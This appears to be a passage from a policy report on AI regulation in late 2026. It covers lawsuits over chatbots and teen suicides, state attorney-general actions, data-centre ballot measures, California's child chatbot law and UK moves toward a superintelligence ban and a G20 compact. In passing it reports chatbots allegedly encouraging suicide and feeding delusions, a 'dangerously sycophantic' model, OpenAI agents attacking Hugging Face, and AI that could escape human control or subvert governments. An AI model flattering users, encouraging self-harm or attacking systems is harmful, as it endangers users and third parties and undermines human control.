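xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. In a brief supporting California on the speech claim, lawyers at Columbia University argued that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*). At a hearing on 18 November 2026, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Judges' questions are an uncertain guide to their ruling. If California wins, SB 53 will be easier to defend, because its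 main duties are also disclosures, though the decision would not bind courts in New York or Illinois.

California defended its law, which has stayed in force throughout the case. OpenAI and Anthropic are complying with it, according to *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* in Mother Jones, whose publisher supports the state in court. Colorado's attorney general disliked the law he had to defend and agreed not to enforce it. xAI therefore got far more from Colorado, which was willing to settle, than from California, which made the company prove its case.

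### Families against Character.AI and OpenAI

People who want stricter rules have also used the courts, through product liability law, which lets people injured by a defective product claim damages from its maker. The law applies to new products without a new statute, so families could sue chatbot companies before legislatures had decided what those companies owed children.

Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, brought the best-known early case in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders. She alleged that the service lacked basic safeguards and did not respond adequately when her son wrote about harming himself.

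An early ruling let the case proceed and went against Character.AI on two points that other courts will also face. The court treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims were about its design. It was also not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If other judges share that doubt, xAI's claim about Grok's answers also weakens.

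In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately public (Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The families received some redress, but no jury heard the evidence. A settlement also creates no precedent, so other chatbot companies can still contest the same points.

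Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in autumn 2025. The suits probably contributed, although the company also faced investigations by several states and heavy public criticism. The Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) credits the cases with drawing lawmakers' attention to the subject. California passed chatbot safety laws in 2025, and Colorado's legislature passed one in May 2026, the same month it cut back the state's AI Act. From 2027, chatbot operators in Colorado must estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence and have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

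Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 showed how easily a voluntary change can be undone. Forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Oregon's attorney general later secured an independent monitor to review the proposed sale of users' private chats (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). In early December, Character.AI said that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the sale would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18.

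OpenAI is fighting a larger group of cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about methods. OpenAI denied causing his death and pointed to his "misuse" of the product in breach of its terms. It also introduced parental controls and stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, but relaxed some related mental health restrictions a month later, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. No court had ordered these changes or prevented OpenAI from loosening the restrictions.

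Seven more suits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too ready to flatter and agree (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought twelve cases together under one judge. This avoids repeated arguments over the same evidence and makes an early ruling on a shared question much more important.

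One question the cases share is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software based service", and product liability generally does not apply to services. Another is whether Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, also covers text that a chatbot writes. TNW (2026) reported in June that courts had rejected this defence for chatbots. Plaintiffs must also show that a design choice caused a particular death, which is difficult when the person had other troubles, as OpenAI says Raine did.

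OpenAI has accused plaintiffs of "forum shopping", or choosing a favourable court. After Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself, his estate sued the company in federal court and hers sued in state court, both alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss his estate's case, arguing partly that splitting the claims between courts was improper. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because the two deaths raised different questions, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

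Some families want more than damages. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026. They are asking the court to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). That would amount to approval before use, which even the Illinois frontier law does not require. A judge could impose it only on OpenAI, and would have to supervise a technical standard that no legislature has written. Damages are more likely, and they affect other companies only by making them fear similar claims.

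### The state attorneys general

An attorney general can sue on behalf of a whole state without waiting for a family to come forward. In 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to large technology companies promising to use "every facet" of their authority to protect children from predatory AI products (Orrick, 2025). Similar claims against social media companies have since succeeded. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found Meta and Google liable for harm to young users and awarded a combined $381 million, and Meta reached a major settlement with the states in August.

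State attorneys general can also use investigations to obtain information that no AI law requires a company to publish. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena for a coalition of 42 states, seeking records on how it keeps users engaged, how it treats minors and what it knows about sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

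Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states did so on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI deceived the public, especially parents, by saying its products were safe while it knew of serious dangers and rushed its testing. They also cite the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa has brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

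None of these eight states has a frontier safety law like California's. Their attorneys general did not need one to sue, because general consumer protection laws already prohibit deceiving customers. They could therefore avoid the veto points that blocked bills in Utah and Florida. California's own suit against OpenAI in November also relied on older laws.

However, a deception claim punishes a company for falling short of what it said, so a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. Laws such as SB 53 partly close this gap by requiring large developers to make safety commitments. The nine states' cases could also be decided differently, because each state has sued in its own courts, and appeals may take years.

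Federal preemption would probably not block most of these cases, because both the White House's framework and the FRONTIER Act would leave in place the general laws the cases rely on.

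## Local votes and elections: data centre limits and the 2026 midterms

A city or county has much less power over AI than a state does, but its voters can often use that power directly. Local governments decide whether data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, can be built on a piece of land. They can refuse a permit, decline to rezone farmland for industry, or withhold tax breaks. States can also control access to electricity. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), Governor Greg Abbott of Texas froze new grid connections for data centres in August 2026, after requests exceeded five times the grid's record peak. MultiState notes that citizens in 23 states can put their own proposals on the ballot.

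A county can refuse a data centre but cannot require a developer to test a model, because its powers cover only land inside its borders and the company can train the model elsewhere. California and Illinois also bar their cities from writing rules on frontier AI. A campaign that moves to the local level therefore has to shift its focus from how companies build AI to where they put data centres.

Some of these campaigns followed a defeat at a higher level of government. According to MultiState, communities around the country turned to local ballots after Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centres. The connection is clearest in Maine, where four towns approved limits in November.

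### The measures of November 2026

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026 and chose the stricter option in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) cites a September count in which 31 of 38 measures had qualified through citizen petitions.

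| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 |
| Banned most or only large data centres | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 |
| Paused development for six months | 3 | Maine |
| Required a public vote on certain large projects | 2 | Ohio 1, Wisconsin 1 |
| Introduced zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Required financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio |
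| Advised officials against data centres | 2 | Illinois |
| Declined to advise officials in favour of them | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 |
| Rejected a rezoning, permitted use or development deal | 6 | Ohio 5, Nevada 1 |
| Rejected a review requirement | 1 | North Dakota |

Nine of the 40 results only advise officials. The rest have legal force, though some affect a single site.

Ohio voters approved 15 limits on data centres and rejected six proposals that favoured them, according to the full list of 21 measures in 18 communities in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Several outlets reported instead that voters approved 21 restrictions. Four of the six rejected proposals concerned land in the city of Wilmington. The most common limit was a ban on sites that draw more than 25 megawatts, a threshold aimed at the largest facilities. Support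 for the 15 limits ranged from 53% in Sprigg Township to 87% in the village of Perry. Voters also removed the mayor of Urbana and three city commissioners in Piqua.

These votes will mostly affect future projects. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state law often protects projects that already have approval. Owners of existing data centres may profit, because new competitors will find it harder to build. But some limits will be hard to undo. Monterey Park in California banned data centres in June with 88% of the vote, and only another public vote can lift the ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

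Supporters of data centres can change venue too. The Trump administration has promoted building them on federal land, partly to get around state and local opposition, according to *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), in which the partisan outlet American Journal News summarises reporting by ProPublica. At least a dozen Democrats in Congress have backed bills to forbid this.

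### Electricity bills, water and distrust of AI

Most opponents of data centres object to their local effects. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March 2026 that 71% of Americans opposed one near them, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Concern about AI itself accounted for most of the remaining answers.

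A New York Times and Siena University poll in September found somewhat more concern about AI. 32% named water or the environment as their main worry, 18% a general distrust or dislike of AI, and 10% the regulation of AI, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). Distrust of AI can also mean fear of losing a job or dislike of chatbots, so probably well under the combined 28% were thinking about catastrophic risks. The researcher Andy Masley, who reviewed several polls, also concluded that local environmental and economic harms drive the opposition (Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*).

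Evan Swarztrauber, a technology policy consultant, argued on a Broadband Breakfast panel that most Americans dislike data centres, even though most do not live next to one, because they direct their fear of the technology at the buildings. He may be partly right, but a household far from any data centre can still pay more for electricity because of one.

The campaigns talked mostly about bills, water and land. Austin Baurichter, an organiser of the group Conserve Ohio, said he would gladly give up some of his internet connection "so that I can drink water" (WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026)). The new rule in Grove City, Ohio, uses acres, megawatts and gallons of water as its measures. None of the 41 measures regulates how a company trains or tests a model.

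### From town ballots to a national moratorium

Conserve Ohio is now seeking a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts through a constitutional amendment. It missed the July deadline for the 2026 ballot and is aiming for November 2027. An amendment needs valid signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, so high turnout in November 2026 will raise the requirement from about 413,000 signatures to about 459,000. Baurichter estimated that the group had roughly 150,000.

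Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants to limit data centres nationally and bring AI safety back into the debate. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a national moratorium bill on 25 March 2026, when more than 100 communities had already adopted their own moratoriums, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws meeting a list of conditions. One is that the federal government must review and approve AI products before release. Others concern jobs, electricity bills, the climate and a local right to refuse a data centre. The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to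 respond by building abroad.

The bill thus uses control over buildings as leverage for rules on models, in a way a county cannot. After the election, Sanders cited the local results and wrote "National data center moratorium now", as quoted in Business Standard's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble*. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called more broadly for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*.

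The local results are weak evidence of support for any of this. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count about 266,000 votes on the local measures. By comparison, nearly 4.6 million people voted in Ohio's election for governor alone. In most of the places that voted on local measures, residents had also already organised a petition. In the September poll, 56% of likely voters favoured limits on AI data centres, but only 38% supported banning new ones entirely. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts that communities may reject data centres but objects to a national ban because it would take that decision away from them.

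Slade and colleagues, who write for an advocacy group, counted at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had supported a federal moratorium. A bill needs 218 votes to pass the House if every member is present, and President Trump, who strongly supports data centres, could still veto it.

### California's chatbot bill and the rival initiatives

State ballots can do more than local ones because voters in some states can pass statutes that regulate AI products directly. In October 2025, California Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept chatbots from anyone under 18 unless the company could ensure that the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm (Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026)). Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had co-sponsored the bill, and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed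 it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

The group's founder, Jim Steyer, responded by filing a ballot initiative. A California governor cannot veto a law that voters adopt, so the initiative would avoid a veto by Newsom. OpenAI then filed a rival initiative. It largely repeated existing law, while Steyer's contained new bans, and each provided that the one with more votes would prevail, CalMatters (2026) reported.

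The two sides merged their proposals on 9 January 2026 as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The joint proposal required companies to estimate users' ages and undergo independent safety audits, and barred them from fostering emotional dependency in children, according to Common Sense Media (2026). It omitted a clause from Steyer's version that would have let families sue AI companies, according to a news report carried by MEXC. Lehane of OpenAI and Steyer both said they might withdraw the initiative if the legislature acted.

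Other child safety groups objected. The first emails inviting them to join had not disclosed OpenAI's involvement, according to an encyclopedia article on the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. One critic told LAist that once voters passed the law, the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change it, making it hard to respond to new dangers. After Common Sense Media met its critics in February, the sponsors put the initiative on hold and opened talks with legislators. In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and others asked OpenAI to withdraw it completely. They argued that the initiative, which never reached the ballot, would limit families' ability to sue and let a company write its own rules.

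The legislature passed SB 1119 instead, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's public support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators of companion chatbots must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Those that admit children must also assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot, prepare for conversations about suicide, and by default limit a child to two hours a day.

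The new law regulates children's access in many cases where the vetoed bill would have prohibited it. Supporters waited about eleven months after the veto for a milder rule, much as they had with SB 53. The initiative probably helped persuade OpenAI and the legislature to negotiate, since both had reason to prefer a negotiated bill to a contested public vote. But its sponsors had shelved it months before the law passed, and the Raine family's campaign gave legislators a strong reason to act even without it.

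### Replacing the people who hold a veto

Campaigners blocked by a governor or a committee chair can also try to elect someone else. Both sides of the AI debate did this in 2026 through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future opposes strict AI rules and has received money from the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stricter rules and has ties to Anthropic.

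*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes where some of the money went. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million during the campaign and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to help Republicans, though not all of it through AI groups. A Public First PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee survive a Democratic primary in March. Both groups largely stayed out of contested general elections. Building the Future, a new group close to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost.

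The industry's money may have had more effect in the primaries. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for the US House after heavy spending by technology interests. Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored Colorado's original AI Act and campaigned on his record of regulating AI, won a House seat in November. Two races are too few to show whether writing AI laws helps a candidate, but Bores's defeat may still make other legislators hesitate to write them.

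The larger changes were in the states. Democrats took six governorships from Republicans, for a total of 30, and won full control of government in six more states, according to Lau and colleagues. Full control should make AI bills easier to pass in those states. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to halt data centre approvals until the legislature protects residents, but Republicans still hold the state Senate. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, supports a conditional moratorium, which Baurichter dismissed as "political doublespeak".

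Democrats also took the attorney general's office from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Nathan Johnson, who won in Texas, promised to spend 30 days checking existing laws for gaps on AI, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Iowa and Kansas are among the states that sued OpenAI in October, so their new attorneys general will inherit those cases.

### How much AI influenced voters

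In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). The figure was 55% in Ohio and 57% in Texas, and these voters leaned towards the Democrats. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis which found that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data centre construction were the most likely to lose their seats.

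However, the Cato Institute notes that fewer than 1% of voters in an October poll named AI and data centres as their most important issue, and that the subject came tenth of eleven in a Gallup ranking. In the September poll, 42% of voters trusted Republicans on data centres and 40% trusted Democrats.

The two sets of polls are compatible, because a voter can call many issues a major factor but only one the most important. Electricity bills are also part of the cost of living, which mattered more to voters. Newsweek's finding is hard to interpret because Republicans lost almost everywhere that year and their president championed data centres. Abbott's defeat is also hard to interpret, because he had frozen new grid connections three months before the election and still lost. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", but Keith Durkin, who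 directs a civics institute at Ohio Northern University, cautioned against attributing that result directly to data centres (FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026)).

AI probably moved some votes, mainly through electricity prices, but there is no good evidence that it decided who controls Congress. Politicians may still act as if it did. Brown won and Abbott lost, and Blair Levin, a former federal telecommunications official, had predicted in October that those two results would lead "everybody else in the political business" to conclude that the revolt against AI was real.

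## The United Kingdom: a delayed bill and a proposed G20 agreement

Few of the obstacles that stalled Congress exist in Britain. The governing party usually has a majority in the House of Commons, a minority cannot filibuster, and courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in July 2024 after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to do this. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was instead seeking an international agreement through the G20, a group of the world's largest economies.

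### Two and a half years of postponements

In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the government's plans for the session of Parliament, ministers promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. But their list of planned bills did not include one on AI. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a law would follow in 2025. Ministers had in mind a short bill that would have made companies' voluntary promises to let the state test their models legally binding. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that dates from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, would have done the testing.

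The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had planned to publish the bill before Christmas but had delayed it until at least the summer. They wanted to stay in line with the new Trump administration, and they feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

In June 2025 the same newspaper reported a second delay, of about a year. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering copyright as well as safety. The government had proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owners objected, which angered musicians, writers and many members of the House of Lords. Peers tried to use a separate data bill to make companies disclose the works they had used. The dispute dominated the final exchanges between the two Houses on that bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

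The comprehensive bill was bound to be harder to pass than the short version, because it tied the testing of dangerous models to a copyright dispute between two British industries, and neither issue could be settled without the other. The short version would have affected a few companies, most of them American, and had little to do with copyright.

A new parliamentary session began in May 2026, again without an AI bill. By then ministers were giving a different reason. In a written answer of 12 November 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told peers that existing rules already regulated AI, but accepted that the government must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told MPs in May that the government relied on AISI, a growing industry of private AI assurance firms, and "robust regulation at the point of use", according to a transcript on Westminster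 Brief. Regulation at the point of use places duties on a bank or hospital that uses a model, and few on the model's developer. In a June debate, also transcribed by Westminster Brief, Lord Holmes, a peer who has long wanted a general AI law, called the government's approach "wait-and-see".

Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and the bill did not reappear. When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July, the minister pointed to a planned bill on regulation for growth, according to the Lords proceedings. Mondaq does not expect another King's Speech before late 2027.

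The government has kept delaying the bill but has changed its reasons, citing the need to match American policy, the need for a broader bill and the adequacy of existing law. Reluctance to upset Washington or AI investors would explain the delay at every stage, so it is probably the main cause, but no minister has publicly given it as the reason for the whole delay.

### Why a large majority did not help

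Having a single veto player, in Tsebelis's terms, does not help a bill pass if that player declines to act. The Commons gives government business priority on most days, so ministers decide which bills MPs will have time to pass. Even if a majority of MPs favoured a law on frontier models, they might never get to vote on one.

The House of Lords was not the obstacle either. It can delay most bills by about a year, but by convention it does not block those that carry out a manifesto promise. Ministers can also introduce a bill at any time in a session, without waiting for a King's Speech. In April 2025, Parliament passed an emergency law in a single Saturday to keep British Steel's furnaces running.

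This concentration of power makes lobbying simpler. Companies that opposed SB 1047 in California had to lobby two chambers and a governor. In Britain they only had to persuade a handful of ministers not to act, which requires no vote or published explanation. Britain's formal procedure has fewer veto points than the American ones, but the most important is the ministers' decision whether to introduce a bill at all.

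### Two committees ask for a law

Members outside the government can apply pressure through select committees, which take evidence and publish recommendations but cannot make ministers introduce a bill. Two of these committees called for AI legislation in autumn 2026.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, with members from both Houses, reported on 14 September. It found that British law applies to AI mainly once a system is in use, and that regulators cannot test a system before release or block one that is too dangerous. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* notes that AISI has no statutory power and examines models only if their developers agree. The committee wants a single AI regulator, prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a ban on certain uses. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the committee would also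 ban developing very powerful systems that might escape human control, and would require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to AISI.

While some witnesses thought the law was inadequate, the data protection regulator told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". That is a fair point about privacy, where Britain already has a regulator with legal powers. But the committee was concerned about testing models before release, which no British regulator can demand.

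In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which concentrates more on frontier developers. Its members heard from companies that they would never release an unsafe model. But the companies apply different safety thresholds, and each decides for itself whether it has met its own. Former employees described contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from raising concerns. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, lists the ten gaps that the committee found:

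1. no definition of unacceptable harms or of the level of risk that is too high
2. no legal power to get access to models
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. too little control over training, testing, internal use and containment
5. no compulsory, independently checked safety assessment before a high-risk system is deployed
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses
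7. no power to restrict or halt unsafe development or deployment
8. too few safeguards for models whose release cannot be reversed
9. inadequate rules on liability and compensation
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

The laws in California, New York and Illinois fill some of these gaps, mainly on incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. The Hugging Face attack exposed the fourth gap. For the seventh gap, the committee wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training as well as block a release. None of the three state laws gives a regulator that power, although the FRONTIER Act would give the US Secretary of Commerce a similar one.

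The two committees disagree about AISI's role. The human rights committee would give it a statutory role and a right to see new models. The business committee would have AISI supply the technical evidence, ministers decide how much risk is acceptable, and a separate regulator enforce the limits. Under the business committee's plan, developers may share more with AISI's scientists, who would not decide whether to penalise them. That plan would also take longer to set up, since the regulator does not exist.

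The business committee asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session. If Mondaq is right about the King's Speech, ministers could follow that advice and still not introduce one until late 2027.

### Alex Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September without waiting for the government, six days before his committee reported. He used the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI, a campaign group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, wrote the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer.

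ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the group's published draft, defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. An AI system qualifies if it can seriously damage British security because it is able to subvert, get round or disable the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Nobody can safely build such a system to find out whether it meets the definition, so the draft also restricts three kinds of "precursor":

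- **Resources**, meaning inputs such as computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who uses their capacity and for what purpose.
- **Skills**, including independent hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Developers would have to take precautions against improving their models at these.
- **Accelerants**, chiefly AI systems that carry out a substantial part of AI research with little human direction. Intentionally working on these would be a crime.

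An individual who built a superintelligence, or recklessly risked building one, could face life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

The superintelligence ban's clause on accelerants would immediately affect research that leading companies consider essential. AISI warned in November that developers increasingly use AI to build their next models, and some of that work could become illegal in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, depending on how closely people approve each stage.

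The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, but did not rule out narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Burnham to change his mind (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

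Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November, but did not get one. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 backbench bills for second reading that day, and Sobel's is not among them.

Being listed for debate would probably not have saved the bill. The Commons sets aside 13 Fridays a session for backbenchers' bills and usually has time to debate only the first one or two each Friday. The rest can advance only if nobody objects. On Friday 4 July 2025, members shouted "Object" at one title after another, including a bill on the safety of multi-storey car parks (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A bill with the same title was still waiting for a second reading on 13 November 2026. Thirteen of the 22 bills listed that day belonged to the Conservative MP for Christchurch.

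### How ControlAI combined two demands

ControlAI began its campaign in Parliament with no contacts there, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It recruited members of both Houses, and the Lords then held two debates on superintelligence. On 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to recognise the danger of extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked ministers about an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

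The group's supporters also tried to attach a rule to a government bill, which would give the rule parliamentary time that backbench bills lack. Republicans in Congress had tried something similar with their moratorium on state AI laws. On 18 March 2026 Sobel and MPs from several parties proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system as a last resort. Members of the Lords later proposed similar powers. The government rejected this "kill switch". The Cabinet Office said that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing a system elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

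The first clause of ControlAI's bill addresses that objection. One of its stated purposes is to secure "demonstrable progress towards an international agreement" to prohibit superintelligence, and ministers would have a duty to pursue one. *UK ASI Draft Bill* calls the domestic ban a first step towards that agreement. Each demand is meant to support the other. Campaigners can cite the international duty if ministers object that a British ban would be useless alone, and the ban gives ministers an answer if other governments ask why they should negotiate with Britain.

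The campaign also extends to the United States. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI writes that the group has shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties, and that an American ban would also need agreements with other countries. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar law. The activists in Keck and Sikkink's boomerang model turn abroad after a defeat at home, but ControlAI started in several countries at once and asked each to press for the same treaty, so success in one could help in the others.

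Combining the demands also carries a risk, because a government can accept only the easier one. Ministers can easily promise to raise AI at a summit, and doing so imposes no duties on any company. The September letter asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an agreement. He refused to support the bill, but that same month he promised to put AI at the centre of the presidency and to seek a single set of global principles and standards, as Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reported. Other MPs kept asking for both. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru planned to call for binding domestic rules and an international agreement in a Commons debate on 26 October, according to Mansfield's *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (2026).

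### Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact

Burnham gave more detail on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs. He said that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human direction, and that nations must agree that humans will always keep control. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at the 2027 leaders' summit, which Britain will host. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the summit dates as 27–28 November.

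10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for the proposed compact. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, AI should serve the public, for example in science and medicine, and be kept from people who would misuse it.

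The second and third could become enforceable duties fairly easily, since several American laws already contain versions of them. A government could sign up to the first, human control, in good faith, but making it enforceable would be much harder because nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. AISI told Burnham in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

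AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. His only legislative promise in the statement was to pass the cyber security bill, which covers attacks on essential services but does not regulate the development of frontier models. The compact is much milder than ControlAI wants, since none of the four guardrails would prohibit superintelligence.

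### How the G20 decides

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no founding treaty, no permanent secretariat and no voting procedure. The country holding the presidency that year sets the agenda, officials from every member negotiate a text, and the leaders adopt it by consensus. Their declarations are political commitments with no legal force, so a country that broke the Manchester Compact would face criticism at most.

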